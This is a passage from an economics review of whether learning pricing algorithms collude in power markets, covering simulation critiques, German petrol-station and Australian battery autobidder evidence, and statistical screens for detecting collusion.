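*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) describes a third way to miss the gain from undercutting. At the start of training all programs bid at random, so each one forms its first estimates against a rival that is also experimenting. Suppose the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between €20 and €100. A bid of €60 then wins half the time and earns €1,000 on average, while bids of €40 and €80 each earn €750. A program that learned only from this phase would bid €60, three times its cost. If both programs reduce their exploration together, they may never discover that €59 would now win every auction.

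The same thing happens in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that the best reply in that market to a rival that prices at random is about 1.58, above the Nash price of 1.47. Lambin replicated the market with programs that had no memory and again found prices above the Nash level. Calvano and colleagues had also found gains without memory, but only small ones. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the price increase depends on memory.

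### Testing whether the punishment is real

Programs that remember the last auction could hold the price at €100 for a different reason. They may follow a reward-punishment strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift, in which each bids €100 after an auction with equal bids and €70 after an auction with unequal bids. A generator that undercuts gains €500. In the next auction both bid €70, which costs the undercutter €750, and after that both return to €100. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable if the discount factor is above two thirds.

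To find out how often programs learn such rules, den Boer and colleagues reduced the market of Calvano and colleagues to two prices, the Nash price and the cartel price. A program that remembers one round then has only 16 possible rules, so the researchers could find all three equilibria. In the first, both programs always charge the low price. In the second, both use win-stay, lose-shift. In the third, both use an unforgiving rule that never returns to the high price after a deviation.

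| Where 1,000 runs ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Both use win-stay, lose-shift | 41% |
| Both use the unforgiving rule | 2.4% |
| Both always charge the low price | 3.6% |
| No equilibrium | 53% |

Towards the end of the runs, both programs charged the cartel price about 75% of the time. Many of the high prices therefore came from runs in which at least one program could have done better with a different rule. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the programs do not "systematically" learn to collude. Still, more than two fifths of the pairs learned a reward-punishment equilibrium without being instructed to. Rawat also reports a 2025 proof by Bertrand and colleagues that Q-learning programs with one round of memory converge to win-stay, lose-shift in games of this type. The weaker claim that such programs can learn genuine collusion seems secure.

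Den Boer and colleagues also question the price-cut test itself, in which researchers force one program to undercut and watch the rival's response. They construct a pair of rules that passes the test without being an equilibrium. In the two-generator market, it works like this:

- Generator A bids €70 after an auction in which it undercut B, and €100 otherwise.
- Generator B bids €70 after an auction in which A undercut it, and €100 otherwise.

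If a researcher forces A to undercut once, both bid €70 in the next auction and then return to €100, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. A loses money overall from the undercut if its discount factor is above two thirds. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could bid €70 in every auction and earn €2,500 each time while A sold nothing. B is therefore making a mistake by bidding €100.

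Forcing B to undercut as well would expose the flaw. The example also does not fit all the evidence from Calvano and colleagues. In about half of their runs, each program's rule was an exact best response to the other's. If a seller faces a price above the one-shot equilibrium and still cannot gain by undercutting, that must be because of how its rival would react. The criticism applies more strongly to the other runs and to studies that report only average responses.

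Epivent and Lambin (2024) also tested the opposite case by forcing one program to *raise* its price. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, report that the rival punished this too. A cartel member has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more, so the programs may be reacting to any disturbance, not to cheating in particular. But a program that cuts its price after any change by its rival would still deter undercutting, so the finding is better evidence of what the programs learned than of whether undercutting was profitable.

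Lambin goes further and argues that the high prices and the apparent punishment both arise because the bidders learn at the same time, and that neither causes the other. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's power-market simulation, bids stayed high after punishment had disappeared. This offers some support for Lambin's argument, although market power could also explain the high bids.

Calvano and colleagues have answered some of these points. According to Lambin, they attribute the high prices in Asker and colleagues' simulations to the way the programs explored and to overly optimistic starting estimates. A separate 2021 study by Calvano and colleagues, summarised by Pai and colleagues, placed Q-learning programs in a market where random demand could hide a rival's price cut, as in Green and Porter's model. After long enough training, the programs still kept prices high and used price wars of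 limited length. These wars also broke out after bad demand shocks, as the theory predicts. A simple failure to explore would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Even genuine collusion might come too late to matter to a firm. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, den Boer and colleagues calculate that profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1% of the total. Learning took at least 400,000 rounds. If auctions took place every five minutes, round 165 would come within 14 hours, but collusion would take almost four years to emerge. During those first 165 rounds, the programs price almost entirely at random, and they earn more than the Nash profit only because most available prices lie above the Nash price. If the available prices were spread evenly around the Nash price, the programs would earn 22% less than the Nash profit.

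A power company would not discount five minutes that heavily, so the calculation exaggerates the problem. But when den Boer and colleagues raised the discount factor towards 1 in their two-price market, the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero. They also doubt that firms could save time by training programs in a simulator, because a firm can learn how its customers react only by selling to them. This objection is weaker in electricity, where demand hardly reacts to price and operators publish a lot of data.

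Pai and colleagues conclude that only simple tabular programs have shown credible punishment, and that even this is fragile. Three of the nine peer-reviewed pricing studies they list never forced a deviation, so they could not show that high prices were collusive in the strict sense.

### Batteries that learned to hold back

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin studied this question in electricity storage by simulating a few companies that each operate a fleet of batteries for many households.

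A battery earns money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, and its own trading narrows the gap between the two prices. Suppose the price is €20 at night and €80 in the evening, and each megawatt-hour that batteries move from night to evening raises the night price by €1 and lowers the evening price by €1. Ignoring losses, perfectly competitive batteries would move 30 MWh, and both prices would be €50. Two companies in a one-shot Nash equilibrium would move 10 MWh each and earn €200 each. If they formed a cartel, they would move 15 MWh in total and earn €225 each. Battery owners thus collude by trading too little, but ordinary market power alone explains the drop from 30 to 20 MWh.

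In Abada and Lambin's simulation, a separate Q-learning program ran each fleet. Its only inputs were past market prices and its own payoffs, and its only instruction was to maximise its profit. *Algorithms in Power Markets*, a shorter account of the same model, adds that the programs had no information about the market's structure, including whether they had competitors. They were therefore more strictly independent learners than most simulated generators. They quickly reached profits above the competitive level, at the expense of consumers and total welfare.

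Abada and Lambin call these outcomes "seemingly collusive" and argue that imperfect exploration could have produced them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues summarise this experiment and a later theoretical paper as showing that the programs reached high prices when their ability to explore was limited, but not when they had full computational capacity. The programs also kept too little information about the past to make threats. In a follow-up, *Collusion by mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov ask whether more sophisticated programs make the problem worse. According to den Boer and colleagues, an earlier version of the follow-up found that greater sophistication led programs to defect to competitive prices. That finding is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in *Algorithms in Power Markets* that the profits of such simple programs are a lower bound on what algorithms can achieve.

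The researchers tried three remedies. The first was to add a market participant, which might represent a regulator, with the goal of maximising total welfare or minimising excess profits. To their surprise, it did not significantly discipline the others. The battery example suggests one possible reason. If a public battery moved 6 MWh, the cartel would profit most by moving 12 MWh instead of 15, so the total would rise by only 3 MWh, half of what the public battery moved.

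The other two remedies worked better. In one, each small battery had its own independent program instead of sharing one across a fleet. A single small battery hardly affects the price, so it gains little by holding back. This would reduce market power as well as collusion, so we can't tell from its success which of them had caused the high prices. In the other, the grid operator or another regulated company took an active part in the market while the programs were still learning, to steer them away from seemingly collusive behaviour. That fits the exploration account well, because the intervention changes what the programs experience as they form their estimates. Abada and Lambin acknowledge that both remedies may be hard to put into practice.

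Zhang (2023) tested more remedies in a Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*. Zhang built a simpler electricity market with Q-learning programs, calculated the equilibrium under each remedy, and ran simulations to check whether the programs behaved as predicted. A welfare-maximising participant failed again, both in this market and in Abada and Lambin's model. Limits on battery and output capacity did not improve welfare as hoped either. Zhang reports that taxes, and a scheme of rewards and punishments imposed on the bidders from outside, improved welfare in both models, but describes a simulation in Abada and Lambin's model only for the welfare-maximising participant. The evidence for taxes is therefore firmer in the simpler market.

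The difference may arise because taxes and penalties change what a bid earns, whereas an extra participant leaves the other bidders' incentives largely unchanged. This explanation would apply whether the programs were colluding or had merely failed to explore.

### Regret and the choice of algorithm

If high prices come from poor learning, a firm could profit by installing a better program. Computer scientists measure the quality of learning by regret, which compares what a bidder earned with what it would have earned, in hindsight, by following some alternative rule. In the basic version the alternative is to make one fixed bid throughout:

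$$\text{Regret} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b, r_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(b_t, r_t)$$

Here *u*(*b*, *r*) is the profit from bidding *b* when the rival bids *r*, *b*ₜ and *r*ₜ are the actual bids in auction *t*, and *T* is the number of auctions. If both generators bid €100 in each of 1,000 auctions, each would have earned €500 more per auction by always bidding €70, so its regret is €500,000. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per auction shrinks to zero, whatever the rival does.

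The regret formula holds the rival's bids fixed, so it leaves out how the rival would have responded to different bids. A member of a working cartel therefore has high regret even though undercutting would have cost it money.

Den Boer and colleagues paired Q-learning with Exp3, a standard algorithm with a regret guarantee. Exp3 chooses prices at random but favours those that have earned more. The table shows a firm's discounted profit from the first round onwards, with a discount factor of 0.9999, on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the cartel profit.

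| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Exp3 earns more than Q-learning against either rival, just as €70 does in the generators' table. Two firms that both use Q-learning earn more than two that both use Exp3, but each could earn more by switching to Exp3. Den Boer and colleagues therefore doubt that competing firms would both choose Q-learning. The advantage disappears at a discount factor of 0.95, because profits stop counting before either program has time to learn. All the figures are positive mainly because most of the available prices are above the Nash price.

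### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices can stay high between sellers who could undercut each other without either threats or a failure to optimise, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. They study two sellers of an identical product with fixed total demand, where the cheaper seller takes the whole market, as at 50 MW. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what its rival does, so it cannot threaten its rival.

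Suppose generator B picks its bid uniformly at random between €20 and €100. As calculated earlier, A's best reply is €60, and a no-regret program will learn to bid about that much. A then earns €1,000 per auction on average, and B earns €500. Buyers pay an average of €50 per MWh for power that costs €20 to produce.

B can do better with a different distribution. When the numerical solution of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues is applied to this example, B bids the cap about 37% of the time and otherwise bids between €49 and €100, with lower bids more likely. A's program then learns to bid just below €100. A could be sure of winning only by bidding about €49, which would earn it no more. Each generator earns about €1,470 per auction and buyers pay about €79.

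Neither generator gains by changing its program. B draws its bids the same way each time, and A is already making its best reply to them. B could undercut A in every auction, but A's program would learn to lower its bids too. The equilibrium requires A's algorithm to meet a stricter standard, no *swap* regret, which means that A could not have gained by switching to another bid in all the auctions where it made a particular bid. No program would earn B noticeably more against such an algorithm.

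A's program contains no rule for punishing B. An economist might object that A's learning still has the same effect as a threat, since B avoids lowering its bids because A would then lower its own. But A would do so only because it moves towards the bids that would have earned the most so far, as one would expect a competitive bidder to do.

The price also stays high if B does not find the best distribution. If A uses any no-regret algorithm and B earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays a fixed fraction of the maximum no matter how small the price steps are, and both sellers benefit. The guaranteed fraction is small, and the proof guarantees B only about 1% of the maximum profit. The much higher prices above come from numerical calculations. Prices in this market fall to the competitive level when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms, but are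 high when one seller uses such an algorithm and the other exploits how it learns.

The model makes strong assumptions. Each seller sees the full distribution from which its rival draws its price, whereas even a market that publishes every bid reveals only the bids. Neither seller has a capacity limit, so the result does not cover hours with pivotal suppliers. Owners may also have a simpler way to exploit learning programs. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) on bidders who misreport their values to their own no-regret programs, which can lead to collusive outcomes. A generator could do the same by telling its program that its costs are higher than they are.

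### Why the cause matters

Two bidding programs may hold the price at €100 because each punishes the other for undercutting, or because neither has learned that €99 would win. Buyers pay the same either way, but what a regulator should do depends on the cause. Publishing bids, for example, helps if the programs rely on outdated estimates of what each bid would earn, but makes collusion easier if they have learned to punish undercutting.

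The causes also differ in how long the high price is likely to last. A price that results from poor exploration could end if a firm installs a better program, or if a trader tries a lower bid by hand and notices the profit. If rivals punish lower bids, trying one is unprofitable. The arrangement without threats could also last, as long as one seller keeps the learning algorithm and the other keeps drawing its bids in the same way.

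Blame is harder to assign when a program has explored too little than when it punishes undercutting. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that the traditional approach relies on finding explicit collusion, such as secret meetings, which learning programs do not hold. An investigator could still look for a rule that punishes undercutting in a program's behaviour, but insufficient exploration involves no agreement or threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that future laws might ban algorithms that make threats, but such a ban would not cover the two sellers in their study, one of which learns from its results while the other ignores its rival.

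## What records of real markets show

In a real market, firms choose their own traders or software and lose their own money when the bids are wrong. Records of these markets can show whether the high prices seen in simulations also occur in practice. But researchers see only bids and prices, so they must infer costs, contracts and usually the software. The oldest studies cover markets where people chose the bids.

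### Human bidders

Sweeting (2007) found that the two largest generators in England and Wales held back output in the late 1990s, even though each could have earned more by selling more. Colluding sellers give up such immediate gains, but a generator acting alone might also hold back output to raise the price of its next forward contracts. In Spain, Fabra and Toro (2005) tested whether prices switched between collusive periods and price wars, and looked for what triggered the wars. Green and Porter's model predicts such switching when sellers cannot tell weak demand from undercutting.

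The Canadian province of Alberta provides a more detailed case. Its market is an hourly uniform-price auction, and in 2010 five firms owned about three quarters of the non-wind capacity. About ten minutes after each hour ended, the system operator published every offer for that hour without the firms' names. Firms could change their offer prices until two hours before an hour began. For example, offers for the hour from 5 to 6 a.m. appeared at about 6:10, and rivals could first respond to them in the hour starting at 9.

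In 2013, Alberta's market monitor alleged that firms were pushing up prices by using a report that listed offers without the firms' names. It said that some firms "tagged" their offers with recognisable patterns of prices and quantities so that rivals could identify them. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, checked the allegation against data that included the names. They found that the patterns often identified firms with high accuracy. One firm's pattern stopped abruptly when the monitor announced its concerns, and another's tended to appear when its offer prices were high. Two large firms changed their offers in response to the report, and one of them reacted differently to different rivals.

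The regulator ended publication of the report in May 2017 because it had strengthened market power in some conditions, but concluded that the evidence did not establish coordination in any specific instance. The monitor's report for the hearing did not mention tagging, which weakens that finding. Another expert report concluded that several firms' offers were consistent with each maximising its own profit. Brown and colleagues point out that signalling could also produce such offers. If an auction has several one-shot equilibria and firms use signals to choose the most profitable one, each firm is still making its best reply to the others.

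Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, members of the monitor's staff, estimated the effect on prices in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*. They recalculated six years of hourly prices as if firms had not changed their offer prices after seeing the last usable report. The average price fell by 4.2%, from 59.06 to 56.58 Canadian dollars per MWh. They attribute this difference to market power, not to collusion. The calculation assumes that firms would have made the same initial offers if they had known they could not revise them, which Brown and colleagues consider a weakness of such comparisons.

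### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The main field evidence on rivals that adopt pricing software comes from German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its price reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

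Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect margins to rise anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology. This removes the influence of a station's own circumstances, but it would not remove the effect of another change that a brand made at all its stations at the same time.

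Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, report in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), that adoption raised margins by about 15%. According to the study's published abstract, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. Where all had adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than where none had. An earlier version of the study, circulated in 2020, gave lower figures of 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets.

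Stations without competitors should also have gained if the software had only predicted demand better, so their lack of gains suggests that it weakened competition. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow an increase. Such quick responses remove most of the gain from undercutting.

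The data do not show which program a station used, what the program was set to maximise or whether it learned from its results. A fixed instruction to match every price cut at once would produce the same response. The data also do not show whether competing stations had the same supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. In some of the local markets where "all stations adopted", one vendor may therefore have set prices for every competitor.

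### The software behind Australia's batteries

Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, directly examined the question of a common vendor, using data on large batteries in Australia's main electricity market. The market operator records every battery's bids but not the software that produced them, so Eschenbaum gathered that information from company filings, product pages and public statements. Of 60 registered battery units, 30 had a confirmed provider and 18 a probable one. Removing duplicates and unsuitable units left 52 batteries, 42 of them with a known provider.

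Eleven providers served these 42 batteries, but two of them accounted for about two thirds of the capacity. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 batteries with 2.32 gigawatts (GW), and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10 with 2.19 GW. Concentration was higher within individual regions, which is where prices are set. Of the battery capacity with a known provider, Mosaic had 63% in New South Wales, while Autobidder had 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria.

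The evidence is weaker for Tesla than for Fluence. Seven of Tesla's 14 batteries are only probable matches, typically because the owner bought Tesla hardware, which usually comes with Tesla's software. Eschenbaum also can't see whether an owner changed provider during the study (April 2025 to February 2026). Such errors would tend to hide an effect of shared software, since they put unrelated batteries in the same group.

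### Publishing how full the batteries are

On 1 July 2025, the market operator began publishing the combined charge level of each region's batteries every five minutes, and each battery's level a day later. Before then, traders had to infer their rivals' remaining energy from past bids and output. The change matters because a battery's bid depends on how scarce stored energy will be later in the evening.

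Eschenbaum compared pairs of batteries before and after this reform. The table shows how closely their discharge bids moved together within a day, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect correlation). "Bid level" is how high in its price bands a battery placed its capacity, and "timing" is when it changed its bids.

| Pair of batteries | Bid level before | Bid level after | Timing before | Timing after |
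|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Same software, different region | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Different software, same region | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Different software, different region | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Batteries with the same software changed their bids at similar times even when they were in different regions, which suggests a common update schedule. After the reform, their timing became more closely aligned, especially within a region. Eschenbaum also reports that the reform strengthened co-movement in bid levels among batteries with the same software and region, but their correlation hardly changed and rose only relative to that of other pairs, which fell. The data cover only three months before the reform, which makes it hard to rule out other causes, such as new batteries joining the fleet.

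The reform seems to have helped batteries bid better. Early in the evening peak, their higher-priced offers rose more when stored energy was scarce and fell more when it was plentiful. Eschenbaum also tested altered energy bids and found that at least one would have earned the battery more than one Australian dollar (A$1) extra in 21.7% of sampled cases before the reform, compared with 8.8% afterwards. The same information seems to have made individual batteries more efficient and may have made those with common software more alike, which complicates deciding how much to publish.

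None of this establishes collusion. If two owners' programs make the same forecast of an evening shortage, both will save energy for the evening, even if each program maximises only its own client's profit. To find out whether shared software did more than this, Eschenbaum needed to know whether batteries were withholding energy that could have been sold at a profit.

### Re-running the auction with altered bids

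Suppose the price is A$150 per MWh, and a battery has 20 MW on offer just above that price. Its stored energy would be worth A$130 per MWh if saved for later. If the battery lowered its offer and sold 20 MW for five minutes, the price would fall to A$148. The owner would still earn A$18 per MWh more than by waiting, or about A$30 on the 1.67 MWh sold.

If other firms' batteries with the same software were selling 300 MW, they would receive A$2 less on each of 25 MWh, a total loss of A$50.

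An owner interested only in its own profit would make the sale. If the battery holds back, its bid makes sense only if it gives some weight to the other firms' losses. Eschenbaum calls this weight λ (lambda), the conduct parameter. It is 0 if a battery's bids serve only its own owner, and 1 if they count the profits of other firms using the same software as fully as the owner's. Turning down the sale is consistent with a given λ if

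$$G_{\text{own}} + \lambda \, G_{\text{shared}} \le 0.$$

Here *G*_own is the change in the owner's profit, and *G*_shared is the change in the profits of other firms' batteries that run the same software. In the example, 30 − 50λ is zero or less only if λ is at least 0.6.

Eschenbaum applied this test in four steps:

1. Estimate what each battery's stored energy was worth if it waited, using the previous 90 days of market data.
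2. Take a bid from the evening peak, between 4 and 10 p.m., and move 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant capacity from just above the market price down to it.
3. Re-run the auction with the altered bid and all other bids unchanged, using an open-source copy of the market operator's dispatch program. In a check with unaltered bids, this copy reproduced the official price with a median error of A$0.05 per MWh.
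4. Calculate the change in profit for every battery in the region, and find the λ between 0 and 1 that leaves the least unexplained profit. The measure squares each unexplained gain, so large ones count most.

The test works only where different firms use the same provider in the same region, so it could include only 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries. It covered 49,481 altered bids, nearly all of them in the energy market. The rest were in the markets for services that stabilise the grid's frequency, where too little money was at stake for the test to reveal anything.

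The results depend on the provider's share of near-margin capacity, meaning battery capacity priced close enough to the market price to affect it. "Better fit" in the table is the reduction in unexplained profit compared with λ = 0.

| Provider's near-margin share | Tesla: λ | Tesla: better fit | Fluence: λ | Fluence: better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
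| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |
| 70–80% | 0.31 | 9.2% | 0.00 | under 0.1% |

When the common provider controls between 30% and 70% of the battery capacity near the margin, the estimate of λ is close to 1 and clearly different from 0. Below 30%, the estimate is also 1, but it is unreliable because all values of λ fit almost equally well. Above 70%, too few intervals involve more than one owner for a reliable estimate. Eschenbaum concludes that batteries take account of rivals' profits only once their common provider controls enough of the capacity near the margin. These shares exclude other types of plant, so a provider with half of the battery capacity may still face competition from gas and hydro.

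Even when λ is 1, shared software does not explain all of the restraint. In the best case, 72% of the unexplained profit remains, and for Fluence at 30–40%, more than 93% remains. The method cannot return a λ above 1, and most estimates are at that limit, so a larger weight might fit the data better. Joint profit maximisation would not explain such a weight.

### How well the result holds up

A lower price hurts every battery that is selling, whatever its software, so restraint might appear to protect batteries with the same software when it has another cause. To test this, Eschenbaum replaced those batteries with placebo groups that were similar in number and capacity but had different software and owners. None of 500 such groups improved the fit as much as the real group, for either provider.

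For Tesla, the real group improved the fit by 19.6% and the placebo groups improved it by 13.2% on average, so about two thirds of the improvement was not specific to Tesla's software. For Fluence, the figures were 9.7% and 2.1%. The provider-specific part is therefore clearer for Fluence, even though Tesla's overall improvement is larger.

The timing of the bids also suggests that hindsight doesn't explain the effect. The effect was concentrated in bids submitted in the last 15 minutes before the auction, when forecasts are accurate, and it disappeared in bids submitted more than an hour before. If bids looked like mistakes only once the price was known, the effect should have been strongest in bids submitted long before the auction.

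Hidden costs are harder to dismiss. A battery might hold back because each discharge wears it out or because a contract limits its use. For a model that gives rivals no weight to fit equally well, the batteries would need an extra cost of A$8 to A$59 per MWh, depending on the provider and its share. In two of Tesla's four share bands, no finite cost would be enough. Eschenbaum considers these costs too high because changes to the numerical method moved the estimated value of stored energy by no more than A$11. But that figure measures computing error, not wear or contract terms. The published estimates suggest that the model includes only about A$1 per MWh for wear. The placebo test is a better answer to this objection, since ordinary wear would not lead a battery to protect rivals with the same software in particular.

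Ties between owners are another possible explanation. The provider map lists Eku Energy as a partner in two Fluence-run batteries in Victoria, Hazelwood and Rangebank, each with a different second company. It also splits three Tesla-run units at one Melbourne site between two owners. If the test treats such firms as unrelated rivals, it could attribute some restraint to software when it comes from shared business interests. The placebo groups might not reveal this error, because they may lack similar ties.

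The study does not establish how software would come to protect other clients' profits. A provider could optimise its clients' batteries together, but the behaviour may also arise less deliberately. Suppose a program estimates from past data how far the price falls when its battery sells more. If other batteries with the same software usually sell at the same time, the program may attribute the whole fall to its own battery's sales and sell too little. This would look like protecting other clients' profits, and the effect would grow with the provider's share. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would require access to the software.

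Whatever the mechanism, these results concern shared software rather than independent learning, because the batteries in the test are linked through a common provider. The study does not show that any of them learned a reward-punishment strategy. It most closely resembles the earlier case of competing firms that rent an autobidder from one company.

### What it cost

Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about A$5.5 million a year, with A$3.1 million linked to Tesla's software and A$2.4 million to Fluence's. For each interval, the calculation takes the altered bid that would have earned the owner the most and multiplies the resulting fall in price by regional demand. The median fall was A$1.28 per MWh and the average was A$2.70. The calculation changes one battery's bid at a time, so the estimate would be too low if several batteries held back together, or too high if hidden costs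 explained part of the restraint.

For comparison, an average 100 MW battery in this market earned about A$15 million in 2024, according to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*. The estimated harm is therefore small for a national market, but it could grow, since batteries made up 46% of the 64 GW of projects waiting to connect at the end of 2025.

Battery owners had much less at stake than consumers, who pay the higher price on all the electricity sold in the region, most of which does not come from these batteries. In the sampled cases where giving weight to rivals would reverse the best decision, owners gave up profits equivalent to about A$34,000 a year, while other firms with the same software kept about A$65,000. Such small gains make a deliberate scheme less plausible, though software could still produce the effect without anyone intending it.

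### The industry's reply and the regulator's monitoring

In the WattClarity article, Declan Kelly of Flow Power, an Australian energy company, defends autobidders and argues that their main benefit is neglected in the debate. He says that power companies once needed a team of traders to watch the market, which kept small firms out, but that software lets new owners run batteries without one and take business from the large established generators. The AEMC, whose staff paper Kelly criticises, agrees that autobidders can lower barriers to entry.

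Kelly also doubts that autobidders would learn to collude. Owners can impose their own limits and strategies on the software. Owners' interests also differ, because some batteries belong to companies that sell power to households, while others operate under long-term contracts or support the network. A battery that departs from a common strategy could earn more, and vendors would risk breaking the law for small gains. Kelly thinks the number of participants and the complexity of the market may make tacit collusion impossible, but supports further investigation. In an earlier WattClarity article, Kelly discussed competition problems that autobidders might cause.

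Eschenbaum's results fit some of these arguments better than others. The small sums at stake for batteries support Kelly's point about vendors' incentives. Differences between owners should also make collusion harder, as repeated-game theory predicts. But the chance to earn more by departing from a common strategy does little to prevent collusion if batteries don't take it, and here they appear not to have. Kelly and Eschenbaum also disagree about how much control owners have. Eschenbaum thinks the bids are too complex for owners to override often, but neither offers data on how often they do.

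The large number of participants offers only limited reassurance. In the intervals behind Eschenbaum's result, an average of only 2.2 separate firms owned the provider's near-margin capacity. In Queensland and Victoria, battery capacity was more than twice as concentrated by software provider as by owner. Autobidders may therefore bring new owners into the market while making some of their bids less independent. Fluence replies that bidding systems in Australia use fundamentally different technology from the pricing algorithms that have raised concern in other industries, and that the rules hold battery owners responsible for their bids.

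The AER looks for market power partly by explaining price spikes, such as those of April to June 2026. RenewEconomy's trade article *Charge discharge dominate* argues that new and established battery owners increasingly use the methods that large generators have long used to raise prices. That would be a market power problem even if every battery used different software. The AER has also been reviewing its guidance on how firms change their bids, and Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) responds to that review. Testing how one program responds to another is a different task from explaining a price spike, and it requires data on who uses which software.

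### What no field study has observed

No field study has yet observed independent learners raising prices in a power market. To do so, researchers would need to know that competing firms used separately trained programs that learned from their own results, and see how those programs responded when one undercut the others. In Germany, Assad and colleagues observed quick responses to price cuts but did not observe the programs setting the prices. In Australia, Eschenbaum identified the software providers but not how their software worked, and tested single auctions instead of responses over time.

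The closest Australian evidence on separate programs comes from the placebo groups, which combined batteries with different software and owners. Assuming that batteries gave weight to these rivals' profits also explained some of the restraint, especially for Tesla. This does not establish collusion between separate programs, because hidden costs could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two would require records of what happened after a battery abandoned that restraint, including whether its rivals' programs punished it.

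## How collusion by learning bidders could be detected

Suppose an authority finds a price of €100 in the two-generator market, where power costs €20 to produce. Capacity may have been scarce, one generator may have used market power, the two may have been colluding, or their programs may have failed to learn that a lower bid would pay. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that no single criterion can identify tacit collusion in such a market. Three questions, taken together, come close to separating the explanations:

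| Explanation | Would the price fall if everyone bid cost? | Could a seller earn more in this auction by changing only its own bid? | If it undercut, would rivals make it lose the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | No | No | Not relevant |
| Market power | Yes | No | Not relevant |
| Collusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed learning | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two questions are unusually easy to answer in power markets. The operator records every bid, including those it rejects. An authority can estimate a gas plant's generating costs from the price of gas and the plant's efficiency. It can also rerun the auction with different bids, because fixed rules turn bids into prices. A regulator of petrol stations, by contrast, sees only the posted prices and must guess how many customers a cheaper station would have won. The third question is harder in any market, because the answer depends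 on what the bidding programs would have done in situations that may never have occurred.

### Statistical screens

A screen is a statistic, calculated from bids or prices, that tends to differ when sellers collude. The data are easy to obtain, especially in Italy, where the market operator publishes each offer with its price, quantity, plant and owner. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) used these data to test screens on two Italian cases, neither of which concerned learning software.

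In 2010, three companies owned the only four plants running in part of the Campania region on Sundays and holidays. They bid too high to sell in the day-ahead auction, so the grid operator had to start one of the plants through the balancing market, where it pays each plant its own bid. The companies took turns supplying that plant. Balancing prices averaged about two and a half times the day-ahead price, but the market operator did not suspect a cartel because power from plants in that market normally costs more. An anonymous tip exposed the cartel. In Brindisi in 2016, one company began withholding capacity alone, and a second later joined it, apparently without communication. Balancing the grid cost €320 million more than the year before.

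For each hour, Proz and Huber calculated twelve statistics from the balancing offers, such as their variance and the gap between the two cheapest. They added four from the day-ahead auction: how many offers sellers made, how many the operator accepted, and the volume of each. Withholding should lower these figures. They then trained a combination of five standard machine-learning methods on three quarters of the hours and tested it on the rest. Half the hours were collusive, so guessing would have been right half the time.

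When the balancing data covered only the suspected plants, the full set of screens classified 79% of hours correctly in Campania and 96% in Brindisi. Without the day-ahead screens, those shares fell to 61% and 90%. When the data covered every plant in the zone, the balancing screens alone classified at least 98% of hours correctly.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The smallest dataset had 37 hours, which leaves about nine for each test, and Proz and Huber warn of overfitting. The test hours came from the same episodes as the training hours, and all the competitive hours came from after the collusion ended, so the programs may partly have learned to tell one season from another. An authority would need to know how well a program trained on one case detects collusion in another.

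Even 98% accuracy would produce many false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hours are collusive, and the screen correctly classifies 98% of collusive hours and 98% of competitive ones. It flags 98 collusive hours and 198 competitive ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false.

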